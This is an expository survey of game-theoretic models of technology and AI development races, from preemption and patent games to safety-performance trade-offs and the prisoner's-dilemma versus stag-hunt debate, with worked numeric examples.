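Doubt about the rival also weakens preemption. In *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, Hendricks (1992) supposed that a rival may be an imitator, which can follow but never goes first. An innovator then gains by pretending to be an imitator, because a rival that expects no competition waits longer. Even a slight doubt stops the firms from competing away all the gains from delay. The effect is modest in the example, where a 10 percent chance of facing an imitator moves the earliest launch from 0.9 to about 1.1 years and raises an innovator's expected payoff from 96 to about 100.

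Hendricks cites an experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey with the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the pot grow. In theory the first player ends it at once, but that happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results fitted well with a model in which players think there is a small chance that their opponent is an altruist.

Launching second can also be better than launching first. In one model that Hoppe describes, nobody knows whether the technology is good until a firm adopts it. The firms race to be first if success is likely enough; otherwise, each waits for the other to take the risk. Near the point where racing gives way to waiting, a slightly lower chance of success can make both firms better off because it stops the race. Expensive development has a similar effect when quality improves with time, since the second firm can enter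 with a better product.

Hoppe reviews evidence of both patterns. In the 1960s, American daily newspapers were less likely to adopt offset presses if their only local rival had closed, which suggests that rivalry had sped up adoption. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied 50 markets and found that almost half of the pioneers failed and that later entrants did better on average.

### Improving a product in secret

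In the launch game, both firms know exactly how good the technology is at every date. In *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011), each firm improves its innovation in secret. Improvements arrive at random times and vary randomly in size. Both firms pay for research until one of them releases, and the first to release gets the larger payoff. Each firm knows the value of its own innovation, but all it knows about its rival's progress is that the rival hasn't released yet.

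In the equilibrium studied, a firm releases once its innovation is worth more than a threshold that falls over time. If the rival goes a long time without releasing, that is bad news for the firm, because the rival has had more time to collect improvements and is probably closer to releasing.

Suppose improvements arrive once a year on average and add an average of $10 million in value, with many small ones and a few large ones (an exponential distribution). Research costs $2 million a year, the discount rate is 20 percent and the loser gets nothing. Waiting another year then brings a firm an average of $8 million after research costs. The firm must weigh this gain against the interest on the value it could have had now and the risk of losing that value to a rival.

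At the start, the rival has nothing and could reach the threshold only through one very large improvement. The firm therefore sets its release threshold at about $35 million, where waiting costs $6.9 million a year in interest and another $1.1 million from the risk of being beaten. After a very long time, the firm has to assume that any improvement will make its rival release. The threshold then approaches $6.7 million, where interest costs $1.3 million a year and the risk of being beaten costs $6.7 million.

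If both firms could see each other's progress, the threshold would not start high. In the example, they would stop by the time the combined value of their two innovations reached $13.3 million. Each firm would release early because it knew the other was about to. Secrecy therefore slows release. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012) likewise found in *Potential competition in preemption games* that private information preserves some of the gains from waiting when a firm doesn't know whether it has a competitor.

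Hopenhayn and Squintani show that a stronger patent, which lets the innovator keep more of the value, can make firms release later because it also raises the value of future improvements. This happens when research is expensive compared with the cost of developing the finished product. In the example, doubling the innovator's share of the value raises the long-run threshold from $6.7 million to $7.5 million, measured in the original values.

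Hopenhayn and Squintani's follow-up, *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (2016), estimates the social value lost when firms patent too early. In the model, the value of a secret breakthrough grows at a slowing rate until a firm patents it. They calibrated an extended version to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. The socially best research time was 43 percent longer than the time firms took, and the innovations firms patented had only 62 percent of the social value of the best ones. The size of this loss depends on how fast an innovation gains value, which they could not observe, so they chose that growth to approximate the research times and rates of return in the data.

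### Choices for a model of AI labs

A modeler who applies these games to AI labs first has to decide what labs can see. Anyone can test a model that a rival has released, but a rival's unreleased research is much harder to observe. The modeler could therefore assume that launches are visible and progress is hidden, as Hopenhayn and Squintani do. If progress were visible too, for example because a rule made labs disclose it, a laggard could give up, which would leave fewer labs racing, but labs that are close together could release sooner.

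Whether a laggard can leapfrog the leader depends partly on how progress happens. A leader that keeps working stays ahead if capability comes from steadily accumulated experience, but a laggard can take the lead with one success if capability depends on separate breakthroughs. The modeler also has to decide what a laggard earns. The sharpest preemption results assume that two full research programs can't both be profitable, but a lab in second place may still cover its costs by selling its models, and could then stay in the race even with little hope of leading.

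The last modeling choice is whether to treat release as a separate decision from discovery. Gan's model does not separate them. If a lab can hold back a finished system, it can use the delay for safety testing, but fear of a rival's launch will shorten that delay. The AI release models of 2025 and 2026 examine this tradeoff. When the two decisions are separate, a larger prize makes a lab work harder to reach the discovery, but it may also make the lab wait longer before releasing it.

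## Safety traded for speed: the first AI race models, 2013 to 2024

In the first models of AI races, a team can finish sooner by skipping precautions, but if its system then fails, every team suffers. This differs from patent races and launch games, where hurrying costs a firm money. Researchers call the choice between speed and precaution the safety-performance trade-off. Their models of it from 2013 to 2024 are purely theoretical. Because nobody had data on AI races, they picked parameter values to show what could happen.

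*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most of the others start from. In it, n teams compete to be first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s. Only the team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

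A team that takes every precaution loses one point of score, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. If μ is 4, two teams are 1.33 points apart on average, which is more than either could gain by dropping every precaution. The average gap falls to 0.17 points if μ is 0.5, and precautions then usually decide the race.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is the gain from winning instead of losing, divided by the gain from winning instead of suffering a disaster, so a team can have enmity without hating its rivals. A lab that values its own success at 10, a rival's at 5 and a disaster at −90 has an enmity of 5/100, or 0.05.

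### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues solved the game for three settings. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is plausible because a team can know its budget and staff without knowing how hard AI is to build.

Suppose two teams both choose s, so each wins half the time. One considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
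2. Winning in its rival's place is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is es. The expected gain is therefore ε × es/μ.
3. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe by ε. The expected loss is ε/2.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so es/μ = ½ and s = μ/(2e). With n teams, s = μ/(ne). If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

In the second setting, each team knows only its own capability. A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has more to lose by making its AI less safe. The equilibrium is

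s = x ÷ (1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability, and the more capable team always wins. If μ is also 1, the winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the risk of disaster is 67 percent.

In the third setting, everyone knows everyone's capability. The outcome then depends on the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses s, the second team can overtake only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It would get about s − Δ by winning and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. Two teams that know they are level therefore take no precautions.

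Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster. This table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to eight cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | ½ | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
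| 2 | ½ | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 | ½ | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | ½ | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Risk falls when capability matters more and when enmity is lower. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

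### How knowing more raises the risk

Teams are safest in every row when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' progress. They all have the same chance of winning, and no team finds out that it is behind or that a rival is close.

Of the other two settings, private information is dangerous when every team is weak, and public information is dangerous when the top two teams are close. Take two teams with enmity 1 and μ = 4. If each knows only its own capability, the winner cuts corners only when both teams' capabilities are below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. If capabilities are public, the winner cuts corners whenever the gap is below 1, which happens 44 percent of the time. As μ grows, the chance that all n teams are weak falls as 1/μⁿ, but the chance that the top two are close falls only as 1/μ.

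Low enmity can reverse the order, making public knowledge safer than private knowledge. With two teams, e = ½ and μ = 1, the risk is 42 percent under public knowledge and 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability. In this case, a leader is completely safe if it can see that it is half a point ahead, but never if it can't see its lead.

Armstrong and colleagues called the danger from knowing more an information hazard, meaning harm from spreading true information. They advised merging teams, building trust between them and favoring research where taking risks gains little. Whether to share knowledge or keep it secret depended on the case, and they warned that secrecy could damage trust. In the 2016 journal version, they made these lessons conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

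### What the 2013 model leaves out

In a 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager objected to two of the model's assumptions as extreme. The first is that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. The second is that only the winner can cause a disaster, so the losers' carelessness doesn't matter.

The first assumption produces a surprisingly high risk when each team knows only its own capability. For two labs that hardly care which of them wins (an enmity of 0.05) and μ = 1, the risk of disaster is zero if neither knows any capability, even its own, 5 percent if capabilities are public, and 37 percent if each knows only its own. The weakest possible team never wins, so it has nothing to lose by cutting its safety to zero, and it does so. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut their own safety to stay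 ahead, and this continues up the range of capabilities. The result depends on tiny leads being decisive, so it is a poor guide to any race that involves luck.

Each team also chooses only once. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet in which every team gradually lowers its safety, but their equations contain only the end point. Finally, capability is fixed, so no team can spend more or drop out.

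### Letting teams decide what to spend

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, brought investment back. They modeled the race as an all-pay contest, in which the losers pay for their research too:

chance of winning = a × own research ÷ (b + own research + rival's research)

Here a is the team's highest possible chance of winning, and b is the difficulty of the problem, which can make a team fail even without a rival. The prize is worth 1, and each unit of research costs a team k. Each team maximizes its chance of winning, with the only constraint that its expected prize must at least cover its research costs.

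Each team therefore keeps spending until it expects to break even, which happens when the teams' total research reaches a/k − b. Naudé and Dimitri call this number the team's competition coefficient. Suppose a = 0.3 and b = 1 for both teams, but a unit of research costs one team 0.1 and the other 0.125. Their coefficients are then 2 and 1.4. The stronger team buys 2 units, wins 20 percent of the time and breaks even. The weaker team stays out because it would pay 0.125 for units worth at most 0.1.

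Naudé and Dimitri conclude that only the most competitive teams will take part and that their number will probably stay small, which is good news if more teams mean more danger. But this result depends on the teams' objectives. If both teams in the example maximize profit, they buy 0.67 and 0.33 units and both make money. In a case Naudé and Dimitri themselves consider, only the stronger team maximizes profit. It then buys 0.48 units, and the weaker team enters and buys 0.92.

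They also consider two policies. A second prize for a lesser result makes teams spend more. If that prize is worth a quarter of the main one and a team's best chance of winning it is 40 percent, the stronger team's research rises from 2 units to 3 and its chance of reaching AGI from 20 to 22.5 percent. A 50 percent tax on the winner instead cuts research to half a unit and the chance of success to 10 percent, and above 67 percent nobody does any research. They suggest setting the tax rate by how unfriendly the AI turns out to be.

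The argument that second prizes would also produce a better AI goes beyond the model. In the model, teams never choose how safe to be, so extra spending only raises the chance that a team succeeds.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a safety level of 4 means a four-in-five chance of avoiding one.

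performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

odds of safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets stronger. Doubling both uses of compute multiplies a lab's odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4, which is an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. If θ = 2, doubling lowers the odds to 2.8 and the chance to 74 percent. If θ = 0.5, doubling raises the chance to 83 percent.

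This is why higher chip prices can make the race either safer or more dangerous. Among identical labs, more expensive compute makes it safer if θ is greater than α/β, and more dangerous if θ is smaller.

Subsidizing one lab is harder to judge. In this model, a large enough subsidy always improves safety, because rivals can no longer compete and the favored lab can spend its cheap compute on safety. This result assumes that labs care only about winning. A lab that wanted more performance for its own sake might not slow down.

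The best recipient of a moderate subsidy, such as half-price compute, depends on θ. When θ is fairly high, subsidizing the more productive lab is better than subsidizing its rival, because it widens the lead and takes pressure off the leader. When θ is very high, it is better to subsidize no lab. When θ is low and any lab can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the weaker lab, which would cut corners to keep up without the subsidy.

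Helping the more careful lab can also backfire. If one lab worries more about a disaster than the other, it is often better to subsidize the less worried one, because that lab would cut its precautions sharply if it fell behind, while the more careful lab would mostly keep its own.

Jensen and colleagues checked these findings numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them. They also had little evidence on θ. They cite a study in which language models trained to be helpful and harmless improved at similar rates as they grew, but that is weak evidence about systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

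### Developers who copy what works

The teams in these models calculate their best choice, whereas the developers in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) imitate each other. In its model, 100 developers race in pairs and tend to copy strategies that have earned more. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

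A developer that works safely needs W rounds to finish the race. Unsafe developers work s times as fast and pay no safety costs, but with probability p a setback wipes out everything they earned. Developers also earn some income from products each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. In a short race the prize matters far more than the income.

Two thresholds follow from comparing payoffs per round in a short race. Take the prize divided by W as one unit.

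- Two safe developers get ½ each. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and get s(1 − p)/2 each. Safety pays better for the pair if p > 1 − 1/s.
- A safe developer racing an unsafe one gets nothing, and the unsafe one gets s(1 − p). Safety spreads by imitation if it does better on average against an even mix of the two types, which is the risk-dominance test used for the stag hunt. This requires ½ > 3s(1 − p)/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

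If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe behavior spreads even though everyone would earn more if all were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone, and they think that in a short race, regulating unsafe development helps only there.

In a long race, the prize is so far off that developers depend on product income, and the outcome depends on how often customers or regulators catch unsafe work. In Han and colleagues' example, income is 4 a round and safety costs 1. If unsafe work is caught half the time, safe behavior spreads at any level of risk, but developers would earn more by being unsafe if the risk is below 33 percent.

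| Race | Chance that unsafe work ends in a setback | What spreads | What pays developers more | Effect of enforcing safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | below 33% | unsafe | unsafe | wastes benefit |
| Short | 33% to 78% | unsafe | safe | helps |
| Short | above 78% | safe | safe | changes little |
| Long, half of unsafe work caught | below 33% | safe | unsafe | wastes benefit |
| Long, half of unsafe work caught | above 33% | safe | safe | changes little |

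In a short race, regulation helps over a wider zone when there are more competitors. The zone's upper limit rises from 78 percent with two teams to 88 percent with three and 94 percent with five, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the others.

For long races without monitoring, Han and colleagues report another zone of wasted benefit, at risks between 25 and 50 percent. The zone seems to result from their payoff table, which assigns no risk of a setback to a developer that turns unsafe in response to an unsafe rival. If the table included that risk, the zone's lower limit would rise to 50 percent and the zone would disappear.

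The advice to leave risk-takers alone below 33 percent should not be applied to catastrophic risks. "Benefit" means the developers' own average earnings, and a developer that suffers a setback loses one race's winnings. Han and colleagues tried a version in which a setback also harms the other developer, and the short-race thresholds stayed the same. But the model leaves out the public and the possibility of extinction. The result also depends on counting payoffs per round, which rewards speed even when everyone is equally fast. If payoffs were counted per race, two safe developers in a short race would do better than two unsafe ones at almost any level of risk.

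In the 2020 journal version, *To Regulate or Not*, Han and colleagues add that believing there is a race can start one. Researchers have since run experiments based on this game.

### When knowledge builds up

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, criticizes both kinds of model. In one-shot games, players can't punish a broken promise later. The imitation model has repeated rounds, but it assumes that selection can weed out unsafe developers. Stafford and Trager think that some risk always remains and that it falls on others besides the developer.

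In their own model, two states build up knowledge over time, and progress is partly random. Each advance is useful immediately, but some new technologies harm both states. The first state to reach a distant threshold, which they call transformative AI, gains a large advantage, and the other suffers a loss. The leader can share some of its knowledge at any point.

In one model, a leader can persuade a laggard not to race by sharing technology, even where offering money fails. If the leader promises yearly payments for as long as the laggard holds back, it will stop paying once it is far enough ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its word, so both sides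 have a reason to continue. The arrangement can hold even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

Whether such a deal is possible depends on the size of the gap. If the small advances along the way are worth little, a laggard that is far behind can be persuaded to stay out. If they are worth more and the final advantage is large, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make an offer. In some cases with a large final advantage, the gap must be neither too small nor too large.

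Stafford and Trager compare this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states give up nuclear weapons and receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build a bomb, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager point out that the treaty is not the only explanation, since alliances also protect many of those countries. Critics also worry that civilian help has spread weapons technology.

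This model does not include safety spending. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a companion model from 2022, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In this second model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, finished the 2022 draft on information hazards, and it appeared in print in 2024. They kept the three settings of the 2013 model, with two states as the players, but a higher score now only improves the odds:

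chance of winning = exp(m × own score) ÷ (exp(m × own score) + exp(m × rival's score))

This is the logit formula that Gan uses with arrival dates. The parameter m, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness, plays the same role as the contest sensitivity κ. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning at m = 5 and a 73 percent chance at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

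The change matters most for two states that know they are level. In the 2013 model they take no precautions. Now, if one of them lowers its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by only mε/4. Setting the gain, es × mε/4, equal to the loss, ε/2, gives

s = 2 ÷ (me), up to a maximum of 1

With enmity 1, level rivals choose a safety of 0.1 when m is 20 and 0.4 when m is 5, and they are completely safe when m is 2 or less. Luck also makes rivals safer when they know there is a gap between them. If the gap is half a point and m is 5, the leader chooses 0.64 and the laggard 0.29, compared with 0.5 and 0 in a race without luck.

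When capabilities are private, luck matters less. A weak state cuts safety because it is probably behind, and it never learns whether its rival is so far ahead that doing so is pointless. As m falls, states with private capabilities raise their safety more slowly than states that know each other's capabilities.

So the two papers disagree about whether rivals should know each other's strength. In 2013, public knowledge was the more dangerous setting when enmity was high and capability mattered. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only if the race is also decisive. With enmity 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge is riskier when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. That figure shouldn't be used for other races. At those values, the 2013 formulas give both settings almost exactly the same risk, 49 percent, so a different μ could move the crossing point a long way. (The paper's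 general condition for races without luck also contains a cube where the 2013 formulas give a square.)

Both papers agree that states are safest when they don't even know their own capability, though this is hard to turn into a policy. Real rivals also rarely have either no information or full information about capabilities, and later models let labs see each other's progress after a delay.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that losers are harmless. Suppose the winner's and loser's precautions each count for half of overall safety. With enmity 1, μ = 1, no luck and no knowledge of capabilities, each state's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 percent. A state's precautions now also protect its rival's victory, which it does not value at enmity 1. The effect is weaker at lower enmity but has the same direction in all three settings.

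Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a case of a state that thought it was weak and had poor information about its rival. The space race after Sputnik is their example of close rivals with public information. The other two cases are South Africa's secret nuclear program and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

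With only one case for each combination, the cases illustrate the model but can't test it. The risk in the missile example is an arms buildup, not an accident caused by skipped precautions. The cases don't provide a value for m either. Emery-Xu and colleagues say m is difficult to quantify, and they judge it by how certain people sounded at the time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, which they take as a sign that m was low. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb.

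## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt: the dispute over the two-by-two game, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, much of the debate over two-player AI races has been about whether a player that can count on its rival to pace does better by racing or by pacing too. If racing is better, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and an agreement needs enforcement. If pacing is better, it is a stag hunt, and each player mainly needs to be confident that the other will pace.

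The fact that labs are racing doesn't show which game they are in, because in both games a player that expects its rival to race will race too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that any lab would be worse off slowing down alone, but that is equally true in a stag hunt. The labs' public support for a slowdown doesn't distinguish the games either. In September 2026, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed restraint, but players in both games prefer joint restraint to joint racing. Nor does the labs' behavior show what would benefit them most. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

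### RAND's condition for racing

The two-country model that Abraham and colleagues published at RAND in 2025 allows both games. Racing dominates when the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the prize, is worth more than the added danger, c:

(½ − x) × (A − B) > c

A and B are the payoffs from coming first and second, x is the chance that a country that paces beats one that races, and c is what both countries lose as soon as either accelerates. If c is above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt. Pacing is never the better reply to a rival that races, however large c is, because the rival's acceleration already makes both countries lose c.

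Abraham and colleagues also assume that exactly one country develops AGI, that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and that governments set the pace for their companies.

### The case for a stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states competing over artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, are in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of those who advocate an American race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put survival first. On those assumptions, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous. A state that expects a rival's superintelligence to defeat its nuclear deterrent may attack the rival's data centers first. If AI improves fast enough to overpower every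 military, its developers will have little time to learn to control it. Even a controlled system would give enormous power to the few people who run it.

In their illustration, each state gets 10 from joint restraint and 1 from joint racing, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so weak verification would be enough.

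Another of their examples implies that a state needs much more trust to abstain. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that China is 20 percent likely to build it if the United States abstains. The United States considers a Chinese victory at least as bad as losing control, so it builds. By the same arithmetic, it would abstain only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman say that the trust required falls as the gap between the payoffs from joint restraint and joint racing widens, but it also depends on the payoff from racing alone. If a lone racer in their illustration got 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be 50 percent sure of the other's restraint, rather than 11 percent.

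*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same conclusion from the probability of doom. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds alone gets W if it keeps control of its AI, and D, a large negative number, if it doesn't. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint when

chance of doom > W ÷ (W + size of D)

The threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post responds to Hunter Ash, who had argued that because the loser of an AI race can't retaliate, deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. By the formula, a 50 percent threshold is right only if doom is no worse than losing. The cost of losing doesn't appear in the formula, since nobody can lose to a rival that isn't building.

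One reader replied that winning might be worth as much as doom is bad, particularly to someone who expects superintelligence to end death from aging. That would put the threshold back at 50 percent. The post's author conceded that lab CEOs might well think this way, though government officials mostly don't.

A more technical reply is that a disaster doesn't deter players if it would harm them all equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to deploy first, in which the loss from a catastrophe enters every player's payoff identically and cancels out. In the post's game, the loss cancels out only if the rival will build anyway. If the rival holds back, a player can avoid the disaster by holding back too, so the loss counts in full.

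Racing isn't always the best reply, even to a rival that is certain to race. AI Impacts' 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* works through a case in which unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety. The player should still go as slowly as possible, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's system, and that protection is worth more to the player than the chance of winning it gives up. The result depends heavily on the one-half figure, which is invented.

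### One table that gives both games

A small change to RAND's model produces both games and a third. Let A = 10 and B = 2. Labs that choose the same speed have even odds, and a lab that races alone wins with probability 0.8. A winner that raced causes a disaster with probability d, which leaves both labs with 0. A winner that paced is safe. The payoffs are:

- both pace: (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6
- race alone: 0.8 × 10 × (1 − d) + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 − 8d
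- pace alone: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 × (1 − d) = 3.6 − 1.6d
- both race: 6 × (1 − d)

| Chance of disaster (d) | Both pace | Race alone | Pace alone | Both race | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6 | 7.6 | 3.44 | 5.4 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.4 | 6 | 5.2 | 2.96 | 3.6 | stag hunt |
| 0.7 | 6 | 2.8 | 2.48 | 1.8 | pacing dominates |

Against a rival that paces, a lab does better by racing if 8.4 − 8d is more than 6, so d must be below 0.30. Against a rival that races, it does better by racing if 6 − 6d is more than 3.6 − 1.6d, so d must be below about 0.55. Racing therefore dominates when d is below 0.30, pacing dominates when d is above about 0.55, and the game is a stag hunt in between.

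The last region exists because only the winner's choice matters for safety. A lab that paces against a racer has a 20 percent chance of winning, and if it wins, there is no disaster. Under RAND's rule, one racer endangers everyone no matter who wins, and the same numbers give a prisoner's dilemma below 0.29 and a stag hunt at every value above it.

The post has no such region either, because a lone builder always wins in its game. Its author notes in a comment that one would appear if the loser's system could also cause doom. If both systems are equally dangerous and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is the best reply to restraint when each system's chance of causing doom is above 10 percent. Above about 11 percent, restraint is the best reply whatever the rival does.

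Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same order of outcomes in a game where two firms adjust their speed continuously: only racing at low risk, both racing and pacing at intermediate risk, and only pacing at high risk.

### How the thresholds move

If w is a lone racer's chance of winning, racing dominates in the worked example when

d < (w − ½) × (A − B) ÷ (w × A)

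The numerator is the left side of RAND's condition, and the denominator is what a lone racer would lose in a disaster. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Racing dominates below | Pacing dominates above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| losing is as bad as a disaster (B = 0) | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| second place pays 5 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| second place pays 8 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
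| a lone racer wins 60% of the time | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| a lone racer wins 90% of the time | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| a lone racer always wins | 0.40 | never |
| a disaster counts as −90, not 0 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| a winner that paced also has a 10% chance of disaster | 0.37 | 0.59 |

Which game the labs are playing depends most on the value assigned to a disaster. Two people who agree on every fact about the technology can still disagree about the game if one counts a disaster as losing the company and the other counts it as losing everything.

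The last row matters when applying a published estimate of doom. The post compares building superintelligence with not building it, so its threshold applies to the whole risk. Labs that pace still build AI, so only the risk that racing adds should deter them from racing. The post cites estimates of 10 percent or more from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, and Elon Musk, but these are estimates of total risk and don't measure how much of it pacing would remove.

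The players in all these cases are equal, but Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one state to lead. In their model, a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and C is the harm from that loss as a multiple of the value of a safe win. If the states are level and the winner takes everything, their formulas imply that racing is dominant when C is below about 1.6 and pausing is dominant when C is above about 8.9. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt.

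When one state is ahead, there is a fourth outcome, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both went at the same speed. Pausing is in the leader's own interest once C passes 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.6, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

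This is relevant to a plan that Amodei published in September 2026, which combines a slower frontier with tighter controls on chips for China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes it as a plan for a Subversion world, and objects that in this model the laggard stops when it fears a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas support this. If the gap doubles, the laggard needs a C of 4.1 before it will pause, up from 3.6. But its chance of winning by racing also falls from 38 to 8 percent, which cuts the risk of disaster from about 6 percent to 1. Chip controls therefore make the laggard less willing to stop but also less dangerous, at least if the leader pauses.

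Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible favors a moratorium. But in their equations somebody always builds it, even when both states pause. The parameter they use for uncertainty measures how much luck determines who wins, so this result restates Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that rivals take more care when small leads aren't decisive.

### When the players are labs

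The players in the games of RAND, Katzke and Futerman, and Roussel and colleagues are countries. Replacing the countries with labs changes the payoffs in two opposite ways.

Coming second is less bad for a lab, which can still sell its models, than for a country that expects its rival to dominate it, so labs have less reason to race. But labs also have less to lose in a disaster, because a company can lose only what it has, while a government may also count its citizens' lives. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs firms only their future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the losses to society.

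The second difference can outweigh the first. For example, a country might value losing at −10 and a disaster at −90, while a lab values second place at 5 and a disaster at 0. With the other numbers unchanged, racing stops being dominant at a risk of 0.075 for the country and 0.19 for the lab. The stag-hunt argument is therefore weaker for purely profit-seeking labs than for the states that most of these papers describe. A lab whose owners and employees fear for their own lives would be closer to the country's case.

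Labs have one advantage over great powers, because a government can change the labs' payoffs. At d = 0.1, a penalty for racing of more than 1.96 makes pacing dominant, whatever a lab believes about its rival. Two great powers have nobody above them to impose such a penalty. But competition law may stop labs from agreeing on a pace among themselves, so Amodei's plan asks for an antitrust waiver.

### When labs disagree about the danger

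Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues both leave differing beliefs about risk to future work. The worked example shows why they matter.

Suppose one lab believes that d is 0.1 and the other believes that it is 0.4. The first lab races whatever its rival does. The second would pace if its rival did, but it can see that its rival will race, and it prefers 3.6 from joint racing to 2.96 from pacing alone. Both labs therefore race. If both had believed that d was 0.4, they could have paced and received 6 each.

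A lab that believes d is 0.7 paces even against the optimist, but this removes only a fifth of the risk. The optimist still wins 80 percent of the time, so if the worried lab is right about the danger, the chance of disaster is 56 percent, compared with 70 percent if both had raced and zero if both had paced.

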